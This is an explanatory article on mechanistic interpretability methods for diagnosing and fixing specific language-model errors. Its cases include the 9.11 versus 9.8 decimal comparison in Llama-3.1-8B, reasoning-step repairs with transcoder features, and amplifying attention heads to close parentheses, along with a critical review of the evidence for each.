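# Cases in which finding the mechanism behind a model's behavior led to a targeted fix

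## What it takes to locate a mechanism and fix it

Mechanistic interpretability is the study of the internal computations that produce a neural network's behavior. Most work in the field aims only to explain that behavior. In a smaller body of work, researchers also make targeted fixes, which means they find the internal part, training signal or input feature that causes an unwanted behavior and change it. The more common way to fix a language model is to train it further on examples of the desired behavior, which can work even if no one knows why the model failed.

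Targeted fixes are relevant to a dispute about what interpretability is good for. According to the diagnosis-without-cure argument, interpretability may reveal a dangerous disposition in a model without providing a way to remove it, leaving the developer with a system they know is unsafe but can't fix.

In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) write that finding a mechanism and confirming that it causes a behavior does not automatically give reliable control over that behavior. They regard this gap as an open challenge, not a fundamental barrier. Successful applications make up a relatively small fraction of the literature, according to Orgad, Barez and colleagues (2026) in *Interpretability Can Be Actionable*.

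### The parts of a transformer

The transformer is the dominant design for language models. It splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes them through a stack of layers. Llama 3.3 70B, an open-weight model from Meta, has 80 layers. For each token the model holds a running vector, a list of 8,192 numbers in the case of Llama 3.3 70B, and every layer adds its output to that vector. This running vector is the residual stream. For one layer:

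new vector = old vector + attention output + feed-forward output

Because layers only add, the vector at the end is the sum of the token's starting vector and everything the layers contributed along the way. That is what allows a researcher to ask how much any single part contributed. (Transformers also rescale the vector between steps, which most analyses leave out for simplicity.)

Attention heads move information from earlier tokens to the current one. Each head weights every available token by how well it matches a query computed at the current position, then adds the weighted sum of information from those tokens to the residual stream. For example, in "The Eiffel Tower is in", heads can move information from "Tower" to the last word.

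Feed-forward layers process each token separately. Each neuron in these layers has two sets of weights. The first determines how strongly the neuron activates for a given residual stream, and the second determines what it then adds to the stream. Researchers often describe these layers as a memory, in which a pattern in the input retrieves stored content.

Many neurons respond to several unrelated concepts, so silencing one to stop a behavior may disturb others. Researchers therefore also look for features, which are directions in a model's activations that correspond to recognizable concepts. A feature can involve thousands of neurons, and a model can have more features than neurons, provided their directions are nearly at right angles to each other.

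A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a separately trained network for finding features. It takes a vector from the model, rewrites it as a long list of feature activations, most of them zero, and rebuilds the original vector from that list. Training minimizes

(reconstruction error)² + λ × (sum of the feature activations)

where a larger λ forces fewer features to be active at once. The list is typically 16 to 128 times as long as the original vector, according to Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Locate, Steer, and Improve*, a survey that collects more than 200 papers on putting interpretability to use. For a vector of 8,192 numbers that means between roughly 131,000 and a million features. The reconstruction is never perfect, and small errors can build up if the rebuilt vector replaces the real one.

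Transcoders, like sparse autoencoders (SAEs), use sparse features. An SAE reconstructs the vector it receives, while a transcoder predicts a feed-forward layer's output from its input. *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* (2024) gives the example of a feature for Polish surnames that activates another feature after the feed-forward layer. A test on one sentence might show this link, but the same link might not hold in the next sentence. A transcoder approximates the layer itself, so a researcher diagnosing a behavior can inspect the connection across inputs.

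### From symptom to repair

The work starts with inputs on which the model fails and similar inputs on which it does not. Jalal-Kamali (2026), in *From Behavior to Mechanism*, tested Llama 3.3 70B on 100 requests that conflicted mildly with common values, such as drafting a message with an unkind premise. The model asked a clarifying question in response to 42 of them and gave a substantive answer to the other 58. The experiment goes through nearly every step, but it is better evidence about method than about repair, because it is debatable whether a clarifying question is the wrong response to such requests.

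This kind of contrast can mislead if the two groups of inputs differ in some other way. Jalal-Kamali checked for this with a probe, a simple classifier trained to predict the behavior from the model's internal vector. The probe reached a balanced accuracy of 0.87 on Llama 3.3 70B, where 0.5 is chance. A second probe, trained on a 1-billion-parameter model that had never produced these responses, reached 0.72. The requests that drew questions were more ambiguous, and the first probe's accuracy probably came partly from detecting that ambiguity.

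The next step is attribution, which estimates how much each internal part of the model contributed to the output. Removing each part in turn would measure this directly, but it requires a separate run of the model for each one. A common shortcut uses the gradient, which measures how fast the output changes as a part's activation changes. If a neuron has an activation of 4 and a gradient of 0.5, setting it to zero should lower the output score by about 4 × 0.5 = 2. One backward pass through the model gives these estimates for all neurons at once. They are approximate because the gradient may change as the activation moves to zero.

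Attribution identifies parts of a model that may cause a behavior. To confirm that a part does, researchers change it and watch the output. In ablation, they set a neuron, attention head, feature or direction to zero or to its average value. If the behavior disappears, the part was necessary for it on those inputs.

Activation patching copies internal values from one run of the model into another. *PatchLens* (2026) illustrates it with two prompts and three runs:

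1. The model completes "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Paris", and the researcher stores its activations.
2. The model completes "The Colosseum is in" with "Rome".
3. The model runs on the Colosseum prompt again, but with the activation at one layer and one token replaced by the stored one from the first run.

If the third run shifts toward "Paris", the copied activation was enough to carry the difference between the two prompts. If nothing changes, the relevant information was somewhere else, and the researcher repeats the swap at other layers and tokens. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) note in *How to use and interpret activation patching* that the technique is also called causal tracing, interchange intervention and causal mediation analysis.

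Patching gives stronger evidence than a probe or a gradient, but it still depends on the researcher's choices. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023) showed, in models of up to 6 billion parameters, that changing how the output is scored or how the prompt is altered could change which parts appear to matter. A diagnosis that holds under only one setup is therefore a poor basis for a fix, and the auditing checklist in *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* (2026) includes repeating the experiment with other scoring methods, alterations, random seeds and prompts.

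### Scaling a part and removing a direction

The simplest intervention is steering by scaling. The researcher multiplies a part's output o by a factor α while the model runs:

new output = α × o

If an attention head would add (2, −1) to the residual stream, multiplying its output by 0.5 makes it add (1, −0.5), and multiplying by 3 makes it add (6, −3). Multiplying by zero is ablation, used here to fix the behavior rather than to test what causes it. Researchers usually find a good factor by trial and error.

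Scaling a feature takes one more step because the feature is part of the SAE or transcoder, not the model. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) changes a transcoder feature's activation, calculates the resulting change in the transcoder's predicted output, and adds only that change to the real output of the feed-forward layer. This preserves the part of the real output that the transcoder failed to reconstruct.

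Steering can also add a direction to the residual stream, or take one away. Let h be the residual stream at some point and r the direction to remove, with length one. Then

h' = h − (h·r)r

The product h·r measures how far h extends along r. Multiplying that number by r gives the part of h that lies along r, which the subtraction removes. In an example with h = (2, 1) and r = (0.6, 0.8), r has length one because 0.36 + 0.64 = 1.

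- h·r = 2 × 0.6 + 1 × 0.8 = 2
- (h·r)r = 2 × (0.6, 0.8) = (1.2, 1.6)
- h' = (2, 1) − (1.2, 1.6) = (0.8, −0.6)

As a check, h'·r = 0.48 − 0.48 = 0, so h' has no component along r, while the part perpendicular to r is unchanged. The formula requires r to have length one. The vector (3, 4) points the same way as r but has length five, so using it in the formula would subtract (30, 40).

Jalal-Kamali used half of the 100 requests to find a direction and kept the other half for testing. He computed the direction at layer 40 by averaging the model's activations on the requests that drew a clarifying question and subtracting the average for the rest. Adding the direction raised the share of test requests that drew a clarifying question from 40% to 86%, and adding its negative lowered the share to zero. He then removed the direction at all 80 layers, since later layers can restore it after it is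 removed at an earlier one. Clarifying questions fell from 21 to 9 of 50, and from 23 to 5 when he swapped the halves. Some questions remained both times, so the direction accounted for most of the behavior but not all of it.

### Where the change goes

Steering happens at run time and leaves the model's weights unchanged. It takes little compute and is reversible, but it requires access to activations, which outside users of most commercial models do not have.

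A second option is to change the weights. Researchers can edit stored parameters directly, without ordinary training, or they can train only the parts identified in the diagnosis and freeze the rest. When they train, they often balance two aims: producing the new behavior and keeping everything else the same. Zhang and colleagues rate such localized weight changes as much more computationally intensive than run-time steering, but stronger and with milder side effects if the localization is right. If it is wrong, the behavior may persist or move to other parts of the network.

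The third kind of change is to the model's training data or procedure, its architecture, or its input. Orgad and colleagues cite influence functions, which estimate how much each training example affected a model's behavior. Researchers have used them to find mislabeled examples and improve accuracy by correcting the data. They don't edit an internal part of the model in such a case, but they still base the change on an account of what went wrong.

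### Five tests for a fix

Evaluating a claimed fix requires checking whether it followed from the diagnosis, whether it works better than a control, whether it works on new inputs, what it damages, and whether it lasts.

A fix follows from the diagnosis if a different diagnosis would have led to a different fix. This is hard to show because an edit can work at a place the diagnosis did not name. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023) compared where tracing located facts in a model with where edits to those facts succeeded. The tracing results explained at most 3.2% of the variation in success beyond what the choice of layer already explained. *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (2026) makes falsifiability the standard for this kind of debugging, meaning that the diagnosis must imply something a test could prove wrong.

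A fix can be tested against two kinds of control. The first is changing a random part of the same size, which shows whether the location mattered. When Jalal-Kamali removed a random direction, clarifying questions went from 21 to 19 of 50 in one round and stayed at 23 in the other, which is good evidence that the effect depended on the fitted direction. The second control is a simpler remedy. Orgad and colleagues want interpretability methods compared with prompting and fine-tuning, which often did better at steering language models on the AxBench benchmark. If a fix passes the first comparison but fails the second, the diagnosis is correct but has little practical value.

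Test inputs can differ a little or a lot from those used to find the mechanism. Both halves of Jalal-Kamali's requests came from one set he wrote for one purpose, so his result shows that the direction was not fitted to particular sentences, but it doesn't show how the direction behaves elsewhere. Harder tests use other phrasings, other tasks or another model. The length of the output also matters, because many studies examine the prediction of a single token, while people use models to write long answers.

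The right check for damage depends on the behavior being changed. Zhang and colleagues propose testing general abilities after a change to mathematical reasoning, refusals of harmless requests after a change to safety behavior, and unrelated facts and fluency after an edit to stored knowledge. These tests have to be run deliberately because reading the responses isn't enough to detect damage. In the Llama experiment, even the random direction changed the wording of 42 of 50 responses while leaving the target behavior almost untouched. Changed wording alone is therefore not a sign of harm, and readable text does not show that other abilities are intact.

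How long a fix lasts depends partly on where it is applied. Run-time steering has to be applied every time the model runs, and Zhang and colleagues describe it as more sensitive to changes in the prompt. A weight edit stays in the model file, though later training can alter the same weights. Later layers can also compensate for a part that researchers have disabled, a "hydra effect" that Barez and colleagues list among the obstacles to control. A fix made for one model may not transfer to its successor, and researchers may have to search for the mechanism again.

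## Why a model said 9.11 is larger than 9.8: one error, several diagnoses

The number 9.8 is larger than 9.11, since 9.8 equals 9.80. In July 2024 several leading chatbots got comparisons like this wrong. TechNode's *large language models are rubbish at elementary level math* (2024) reported that OpenAI's GPT-4o, Moonshot's Kimi and ByteDance's Doubao failed to pick the larger of 9.11 and 9.9. ChatGPT and Kimi answered correctly once users added "in terms of numerical value" to the question.

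The added words may have helped because 9.11 comes after 9.9 in some numbering systems. *9.9 vs 9.11* (Liang, 2025) lists software versions, book chapters and Bible verses as examples. A model could therefore fail because it can't compare decimals or because it doesn't read the digits as decimals.

Commercial models now seem to get the question right. GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 did so when Liang tested them in July 2025, and GPT-5.5, Claude Fable 5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Grok 4.3 all did in Opper's *Is 9.11 bigger than 9.9?*, a vendor's poll that asked each model one yes-or-no question. The improvement may have led to a different error. When Liang asked which *version* is bigger, 9.9 or 9.11, Gemini 2.5 Pro wrongly chose 9.9 and explained its answer in terms of decimals. Some models also still struggled with harder comparisons. *LLMs Know More About Numbers than They Can Say* (2026) tested numbers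 written in different notations. GPT-4.1 scored over 92%, with mistakes especially when the two numbers were close, while the best open-weight model with 7 to 8 billion parameters reached 70%.

Finding the cause of the error requires access to a model's activations, so researchers studied small open-weight models. Two of the three main accounts include a fix, both for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a 32-layer model from Meta.

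### Neurons for Bible verses and dates

In October 2024 the research lab Transluce released Monitor, a tool that shows which neurons were active during a model's answer and which contributed most to it. Monitor displays a short English description of each neuron, which Transluce generated automatically for all 458,752 feed-forward neurons in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. A separate AI component groups neurons with similar descriptions and flags groups that look out of place.

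*Monitor* (Meng, Huang and colleagues, 2024) presents the tool and uses the comparison of 9.8 and 9.11 as a case study. Attribution pointed to neurons for Bible verses and for dates, including the September 11 attacks. In both contexts 9.11 comes after 9.8, since verse 11 follows verse 8 and September 11 follows September 8. The natural diagnosis is that these associations interfere with the model's arithmetic.

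To test this on more than one question, they ran 1,280 comparisons. The unmodified model got 55% right, little better than guessing between two numbers. Setting 500 neurons to zero, about 0.1% of the total, raised accuracy to 76% and cut errors by nearly half. The best evidence in the study is the control, in which setting random neurons to zero left accuracy between 54% and 57%, so the choice of neurons clearly mattered.

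It is less clear why silencing them helped, and Meng, Huang and colleagues doubted that "distraction" was the right explanation. A neuron's description covers only what the describer noticed. A neuron labeled "Bible verses" might also respond to any pair of numbers with punctuation between them. Silencing it could then improve the answers even if the Bible had nothing to do with the error.

The size of the improvement is also uncertain. Discovery and testing used the same examples, so some of the gain may be specific to those comparisons. The write-up gives the accuracy for a combined intervention as 77% in one place and 79% in another, a small discrepancy that makes the exact figures harder to trust.

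In a comment on *Introducing Transluce*, one user describes trying the same procedure on a different error. When asked how many r's are in "berry", Llama answered zero. Monitor showed active neurons for currency and Indian cities, apparently because "Rs" is an abbreviation for rupees. After the user suppressed those neurons, Llama answered two. This is an anecdote about one word, without a control.

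### Transplanting attention from a prompt that works

Sandoval (2025), in *Even Heads Fix Odd Errors*, began by observing that Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct got the question wrong when it was placed between "Q:" and "A:", and also when the prompt used the model's official chat format. The model got it right when the question was followed only by "Answer:". The digits were the same each time, so an explanation based only on them can't account for the difference.

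He looked for the difference by activation patching. His first attempts copied the complete output of later layers from the working format into the failing one, and the model produced strings of punctuation and code fragments. He then copied only the attention output and left the feed-forward layers alone. The repair works as follows:

1. The model reads the question in the working format, and the researcher stores what the attention heads at layer 10 add to the residual stream.
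2. The model reads the question in the Q&A format as far as layer 10.
3. The researcher replaces the attention output there with the stored one, at every token position that both prompts have.
4. The feed-forward part of layer 10 and all later layers run as usual on the altered values.

With this change, the model answered 9.8. The same change at layer 9 or layer 11 didn't correct the answer. Copying from the failing format into the working one produced the wrong answer. If the results are accurate, the two formats lead to different answers on this question because of something that attention contributes at layer 10.

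Sandoval goes much further. Layer 10 has 32 attention heads, numbered 0 to 31, and he claims that any eight even-numbered heads are enough for a perfect repair, that seven always fail, and that odd-numbered heads never help. He concludes that even-numbered heads handle numerical comparison.

A difference between even- and odd-numbered heads would be surprising, because the layer adds up the contributions of its heads and nothing in training depends on whether a head's number is even. The claim therefore needs strong evidence, and the evidence in the paper has several problems.

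The first limitation is sample size. Sandoval reports 1,000 successes in 1,000 trials, with a 95% confidence interval of 99.7% to 100%. All the trials used the same question at temperature 0, where the model always picks its most probable next token. Repeating the prompt therefore gives the same answer, though rounding differences in the hardware occasionally change it. The 1,000 trials amount to roughly one observation, and the confidence interval doesn't apply to other questions.

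Some of his other figures are hard to reconcile with this setup. He gives the error rate in the chat format as 95% in one place and 100% in another, although a deterministic model should produce 0% or 100%. He also compared several models by running each one ten times, which can only give error rates in multiples of 10%, yet he lists rates such as 5%, 25% and 85%.

The number of distinct questions is a better guide to how far the repair extends, and there were five:

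| Numbers compared | Answer in the Q&A format | Result of the transplant |
|---|---|---|
| 9.8 and 9.11 | Wrong | Repaired |
| 10.9 and 10.11 | Wrong | Not repaired |
| 8.7 and 8.12 | Correct | Not needed |
| 7.85 and 7.9 | Correct | Not needed |
| 3.4 and 3.25 | Correct | Not needed |

The transplant fixed one of the two errors. Sandoval reports success on four of five pairs, including three that the model already answered correctly.

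His statements about the heads also conflict. In the introduction he writes that the repair needs all 32 heads and that no subset achieves even partial success, but later he writes that any eight even-numbered heads are enough. One table lists a 0% success rate for single heads, while a figure shows every even-numbered head succeeding 100% of the time on its own. The appendix presents a prompt with "Q:" and "A:" as the working format, although elsewhere that format fails.

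He also writes that he tested every combination of one to 16 heads in each group, with 50 trials per combination. Each group of 16 heads has 2¹⁶ − 1 = 65,535 combinations, so the full test would take about 6.6 million runs. He reports four to five hours of computing in total, with prompts processed one at a time. That would require more than 360 runs per second, which isn't plausible for a model of this size.

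Sandoval's explanation for the threshold of eight has a logical gap. Using a sparse autoencoder, he identified five features that he considers necessary for a correct comparison, and he writes that each even head contributes to two or three of them. Any eight heads would be guaranteed to cover all five features, while seven would be guaranteed to cover only four. But some groups of seven, or even of two, would cover all five by chance, so under this explanation smaller groups should sometimes succeed. He reports that they never do. He also acknowledges that he named the features from their activation patterns and did not test what they cause.

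It is also unclear what he transplanted, because the main text refers to the attention output but the appendix refers to attention weights, which determine how much each head takes from each earlier token. Copying the weights would change only those amounts. Copying the output would also copy information the model computed from the working prompt, possibly including part of the answer. In that case, a successful transplant would show that the answer can be copied from one prompt to another, but not what went wrong in the Q&A format.

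Even if every result holds, the repair has little practical use because it requires a second run of the model in the working format, and that run already gives the right answer. A user could instead drop the "Q:" and "A:" from the prompt.

NYU Tandon's summary, *Researchers fix Llama-3.1-8B reasoning errors with 8 even attention heads*, makes the result sound broader by claiming a "60% accuracy improvement" with no effect on overall performance. In the paper, accuracy on the main question goes from 0% to 100%. The 60% is the share of the attention pattern that Sandoval had to replace before the answer changed. He tested in steps of ten percentage points, so the true threshold could be anywhere between 50% and 60%. He reports no test of the model's other abilities after the transplant, so the claim about overall performance is unsupported.

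### Numbers stored digit by digit

The third account is about how models represent numbers in general, and it offers a diagnosis but no fix. In *Language Models Encode Numbers Using Digit Representations in Base 10*, Levy and Geva (2025) studied Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B, the predecessor of the model that Transluce and Sandoval examined.

Levy and Geva found that when Llama added seven numbers, most of its errors were exact multiples of 10 or 100. For a sum of 833, for example, a model is more likely to answer 633 or 823 than 831 or 834, as if it had gotten one digit wrong. If a model stored a number as a single quantity, its wrong answers should usually be close to the correct value.

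Llama's errors followed a similar pattern when it compared pairs of whole numbers below 1,000 that differ in only one digit. It got 6% of pairs wrong when the units differed, 3% when the tens differed and 8% when the hundreds differed. If the model compared sizes directly, pairs that differ in the hundreds should have been the easiest, because those numbers are at least 100 apart.

The researchers then trained probes to read the digits from the model's activations. The probes treat each digit t as a point on a circle, like an hour on a clock face with ten positions:

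(cos(2πt/10), sin(2πt/10))

Zero and five sit on opposite sides of a circle, at (1, 0) and (−1, 0). With one circle for each digit of a number, the probes recovered all the digits 91% of the time for Llama and 92% for Mistral. A single probe for the whole number succeeded less than 1% of the time.

A probe can show that information is present but not whether the model uses it, so Levy and Geva also changed the activations. Moving a digit to the opposite side of its circle should add five to it and drop any carry, which turns 375 into 325. They did this while the model completed sums such as "375 + 0 =". The model produced exactly the intended number in 10% to 15% of cases, depending on the digit, and came close in about half. A random number would match about 0.1% of the time. The digit circles do affect the answer, but with a success rate this low, the model may also use other representations,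 as Levy and Geva acknowledge.

They studied only whole numbers and left fractions to later work. Sandoval nevertheless cites their finding as an explanation for the 9.11 error. It can't be the full explanation, because a model that compared 9.8 and 9.11 digit by digit from the left would compare 8 with 1 after the decimal point and choose correctly. To get the wrong answer, the model has to treat the digits after the point as a whole number and compare 11 with 8.

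*Numeracy in Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, attributes the mistake to tokenization. Models often split 9.11 into "9", "." and "11", and 9.9 into "9", "." and "9", and then compare the last pieces. The same mistake can appear in a model's written reasoning. *Tool-Augmented Policy Optimization* (2025) gives an example in which Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct reasons that .11 is greater than .8 because 11 is greater than 8. This shows that models do sometimes compare the decimal parts as whole numbers, though written steps may not match the computation inside the model. In *Concise Reasoning in the Lens of Lagrangian Optimization* (2025), a much smaller reasoning model compared a similar pair correctly by rewriting 8.9 as 8.90.

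### Whether the accounts are compatible

The three accounts can all be partly true because they concern different things: how the model stores digits, which associations the digits trigger, and how the prompt format affects the result. *What is a Number, That a Large Language Model May Know It?* (2025) suggests how they might be connected. In its experiments, six models mixed two readings of the same digits, as a number and as a string of characters. Stating which reading applied reduced the mixing but did not eliminate it.

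On this view, the prompt's format could make Llama more likely to treat 9.11 as a label, such as a verse or a date, and the neurons that Transluce found would be part of how it does so. This is plausible, but none of the three studies tested it.

The stronger versions of the accounts conflict. Sandoval also tried to fix the error by steering neurons. He chose the eight whose activation rose most in the chat format and steered them toward their values in the working format, but the answer did not change. He concluded that the neurons behind the error are also necessary for correct comparisons, so steering cannot remove the error without breaking those too. Transluce improved accuracy on 1,280 comparisons by silencing 500 neurons, which counts against this conclusion. Sandoval more likely failed because he changed too few neurons, or the wrong ones.

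None of the diagnoses predicts which questions the model gets wrong, either. If Llama compared the digits after the point as whole numbers, it should have failed on all five of Sandoval's pairs, because 12 is more than 7, 85 is more than 9 and 25 is more than 4. It failed on only two. The Bible explanation also predicts an error for 8.7 and 8.12, since verse 12 comes after verse 7, but the model got that pair right. Sandoval suggests that the repair failed on 10.9 and 10.11 because two-digit numbers split into tokens differently. But Levy and Geva note that Llama's tokenizer has a single token for every whole number up to 999, so "10" is one token, just like "9". Five questions are too few to reject any of these explanations, but they show that each is incomplete.

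### What a working repair proves

Silencing neurons for Bible verses and transplanting attention output could both fix the same error if the model's answer is the sum of several influences. Sasaki, Kamoda and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Compare Quantities Using Number-specific and Unit-specific Heuristics*, found evidence of this for quantities such as 110 cm and 1.2 m. The models' choices fit a collection of rough rules based partly on the numerals and partly on the units, and the models didn't seem to rely only on converting both quantities to the same unit. Changing the activations associated with either the numerals or the units shifted the answer.

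An invented example shows the consequence. Suppose positive scores favor 9.8 and negative scores favor 9.11:

- the actual size of the numbers contributes +3
- the comparison of 11 with 8 contributes −2
- associations with verses and dates contribute −2

The total is −1, so the model answers 9.11. Removing either the associations or the comparison of 11 with 8 brings the total to +1, which fixes the answer. Doubling the first contribution brings it to +2 and also fixes the answer, even though nothing was wrong with that contribution. Someone who tried only one of these changes might conclude that they had found the cause of the error.

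A working repair therefore shows that the changed part can influence the answer, but not that the part was malfunctioning, that it was the only cause, or that the researcher's description of it is correct. Transluce's random control does show that its 500 neurons differ from most others, but not whether they matter because they represent Bible verses or for some other reason.

Better evidence would come from questions for which the explanations predict different results, such as whether 9.8 or 9.75 is larger. The number 9.75 is neither a date nor a likely Bible verse, so if verses and dates cause the error, the model should do better on this pair than on 9.8 and 9.11, and silencing the neurons should make little difference. If the model compares 75 with 8, it should still say 9.75 is larger.

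## Correcting reasoning and syntax errors by turning parts up or down

The repairs to the 9.11 error changed a single answer that the model gave without showing any work. On longer problems, models usually write out intermediate steps, which researchers call chain-of-thought reasoning, and one wrong step can make every later step wrong. Similarly, one missing parenthesis in code can stop a program from running. Researchers have tried to correct both kinds of error while the model runs by turning down parts that push toward the wrong answer or turning up parts that push toward the right one.

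### A multiplication that came too early

Zhao, Koishekenov and colleagues (2026), in *Verifying Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Its Computational Graph*, built circuit-based reasoning verification (CRV), a system for finding wrong steps in the reasoning of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. For each feed-forward layer, they trained a transcoder with 131,072 features, at most 128 of which could be active at once. For each written step, they used attribution to graph which features contributed to it and how those features influenced each other. They then reduced the graph to numbers, such as how many features were active, how strongly, and how densely they were connected. A classifier used these numbers to estimate whether the step was wrong.

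One of their test problems was (7*((5+9)+7)). The innermost parentheses come first, so the correct solution is:

- 5 + 9 = 14
- 14 + 7 = 21
- 7 × 21 = 147

The model got 14 but then multiplied it by 7 right away, which gave 98. It added the remaining 7 and answered 105. The repair went as follows:

1. The classifier flagged the step 7 × 14 = 98 as wrong.
2. The researchers checked which numbers had mattered most to the classifier and found an unusually high activation in a late layer. They traced it to feature 91814 in the last layer's transcoder, which they associated with multiplication.
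3. They ran the model again up to the wrong step and clamped the feature to zero, meaning they held its activation there.
4. The model wrote 14 + 7 = 21 and went on to 7 × 21 = 147.

The feature comes after the model's last layer, where the only remaining step is to convert the residual stream into a score for each token, so it can't start a calculation for other layers to finish. The two solutions first differ where the model wrote "Add" instead of "Multiply". Clamping the feature may have done little more than make "Multiply" less likely, in which case blocking the word might have worked as well. The experiment doesn't explain why the model was about to multiply too early.

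In a second case, Zhao and colleagues turned a feature up to correct the model's evaluation of (-(5+(4*9))). The model correctly computed 41 for the part inside the outer parentheses, but then subtracted 41 from −1 and answered −42 instead of −41. The analysis pointed to a multiplication signal that was too weak. When the researchers amplified a multiplication feature just before the wrong step, the model multiplied 41 by −1 and got −41.

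Multiplication was too strong in one problem and too weak in the other, so no single setting would have fixed both, and someone had to diagnose each error separately. These are only two cases, with no success rate over a larger set of errors. Zhao and colleagues describe the first case as a proof of concept and "not a general-purpose solution".

### How well the error detector transfers

Repairing errors this way on a larger scale would require a reliable detector. Zhao and colleagues evaluated theirs with a measure called AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. The detector gives each step an error score, and a user chooses a threshold above which a step counts as wrong. Lowering the threshold catches more of the wrong steps, which raises the true positive rate (TPR), but it also flags more of the correct ones, which raises the false positive rate (FPR). The curve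 plots TPR against FPR for every possible threshold, and the area under it is

AUROC = ∫₀¹ TPR d(FPR)

This is the probability that a randomly chosen wrong step gets a higher error score than a randomly chosen correct one. On a scale from 0 to 100, guessing scores 50 and a perfect detector scores 100.

The researchers used three kinds of problems: Boolean expressions, which combine "True" and "False" with "and", "or" and "not"; arithmetic expressions; and GSM8K, a collection of grade-school math word problems. They trained a separate detector on each kind and tested each one on all three. The last row of the table gives the best simpler method for each kind of problem. In every case, that method used only the model's output scores.

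| Detector trained on | Tested on Boolean | Tested on arithmetic | Tested on GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boolean | 75.87 | 69.59 | 44.37 |
| Arithmetic | 61.58 | 92.47 | 57.04 |
| GSM8K | 45.77 | 55.11 | 70.17 |
| All three | 65.18 | 90.51 | 70.62 |
| Best simpler method | 58.81 | 76.45 | 62.55 |

CRV beats the simpler methods on the kind of problem it was trained for, but it transfers poorly to other kinds. The detector trained on arithmetic scored 57.04 on GSM8K's word problems, worse than the simpler method's 62.55, even though those problems also require arithmetic. Training on all three kinds of problem recovered most of the loss. A developer would therefore need labeled errors from every task where they wanted to use the detector.

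Even a score of 92.47 is less useful than it sounds because wrong steps are rare. They made up 1.2% of the arithmetic data, and to catch 95% of them the detector also had to flag 37% of the correct steps. In 10,000 steps, it would catch about 114 errors and raise about 3,660 false alarms. An automatic repair would therefore interfere with roughly 32 correct steps for every wrong one. CRV also takes a lot of computation because it needs a new graph for each step, and Zhao and colleagues present it as a scientific tool, not a practical verifier.

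### Amplifying the heads that get parentheses right

Rai, Moran and colleagues (2025), in *Failure by Interference*, did not diagnose errors one at a time. Their method, RASteer, ranks parts of a model by how reliable they are over many examples and amplifies the best ones. They developed it for closing parentheses in code. In the line

`print(str(str(454`

the model has to close three parentheses. Rai and colleagues studied seven models with 124 million to 7 billion parameters. All seven have a separate token for one, two, three and four closing parentheses, so the model only has to pick the right token. They almost never failed with one or two parentheses. With four, all four GPT-2 models scored 0% and Llama 2 7B scored 1%, while CodeLlama 7B, which specializes in code, scored 87%.

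The researchers investigated whether the right answer was absent from the failing models or present but unused. They took what each attention head and neuron adds to the residual stream at the last token and multiplied it by the matrix that turns the model's final vector into token scores. This technique, known as the logit lens, shows how much each part contributes to the score of each possible answer. In CodeLlama, head 0 in layer 30 favored the correct token almost 100% of the time for each of the four numbers of parentheses. The full model averaged 96%, so using that head alone would have been more accurate.

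Most other parts were far less reliable. Many were accurate for only one number of parentheses, and many raised the scores of right and wrong tokens together. Rai and colleagues call the reliable parts sound mechanisms and the unreliable ones faulty mechanisms. As with the 9.11 error, the answer depends on the combined effect of all the parts, so faulty mechanisms can outweigh sound ones.

RASteer sorts the heads by how many of the four numbers of parentheses they handle with at least 70% accuracy. Among heads with the same count, it prefers those with a higher F1 score, which combines two quantities:

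- Precision is the share of cases in which a token was correct, out of all cases in which the head promoted it.
- Recall is the share of cases in which the head promoted a token, out of all cases in which that token was correct.

A head promotes a token if its contribution to that token's score is at least half of its largest contribution to any token. The formula is

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

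so a head with a precision of 0.5 and a recall of 0.9 gets 0.9 / 1.4 ≈ 0.64.

The method then multiplies the output of the top heads by a number between 1.1 and 2.0, which the researchers chose for each model using separate examples. Suppose the sound heads favor four parentheses over three by 2 points, and the rest of the model favors three over four by 3 points. The total is −1, so the model closes only three. Multiplying the sound heads' output by 1.6 changes the total to 3.2 − 3 = 0.2, and the model closes all four. If the rest of the model had favored three by more than 4 points, even doubling the sound heads' output wouldn't have been enough.

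Rai and colleagues amplified ten of GPT-2 XL's 1,200 attention heads, which raised its accuracy from 0% to about 100% with both three and four parentheses. When they amplified up to 60 heads, every model reached about 100% in every case, except that GPT-2 Small still failed with four parentheses. The researchers could not explain this exception. GPT-2 Small has only one head that is accurate for four parentheses, but GPT-2 Medium also has only one, and the method worked there.

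Amplifying neurons had much less effect, especially in the smaller models. Unlike an attention head, a neuron can favor at most two of the four answers, because it ranks the tokens in a fixed order that reverses when its activation is negative.

The result is impressive, but the test was narrow. For each number of parentheses, all the prompts came from the same template and differed only in a three-digit number that doesn't affect the correct answer. The test prompts differed from those in the ranking data only in that number. Real programs use parentheses in much more varied ways, and Rai and colleagues acknowledge that their synthetic data may have exaggerated the method's effectiveness.

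The researchers checked for side effects with HumanEval, a set of 164 short Python programming problems. With 20 heads amplified, CodeLlama's score went from 30.48% to 29.87% and Pythia 6.9B's went from 10.36% to 10.97%, a change of one problem each. Llama 2 improved from 11.58% to 17.07%, or nine problems. This is good evidence that the change didn't damage coding ability, although HumanEval doesn't measure other abilities. When the researchers amplified up to 60 heads, CodeLlama and Pythia lost 1 to 1.5 percentage points.

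The gains were smaller in arithmetic, where the researchers amplified 30 heads and tested problems with two whole numbers:

| Model | Addition | Subtraction | Multiplication | Division |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | 0% → 0% | 0% → 0% | 17.5% → 17.5% | 19.7% → 23.7% |
| Pythia 6.9B | 25.4% → 31.7% | 0% → 2.5% | 14.4% → 34.7% | 19.9% → 34.8% |
| Llama 3 8B | 82.3% → 84.3% | 87.9% → 88.0% | 74.1% → 80.1% | 78.2% → 79.9% |

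Amplification can only help if some heads already favor the right answer. That is more likely with four possible answers, as in the parentheses task, than with several hundred, as in addition. This may be why amplification raised GPT-2 XL's accuracy on parentheses from 0% to 100% but did not improve its addition.

### Why an important head can be the wrong one to amplify

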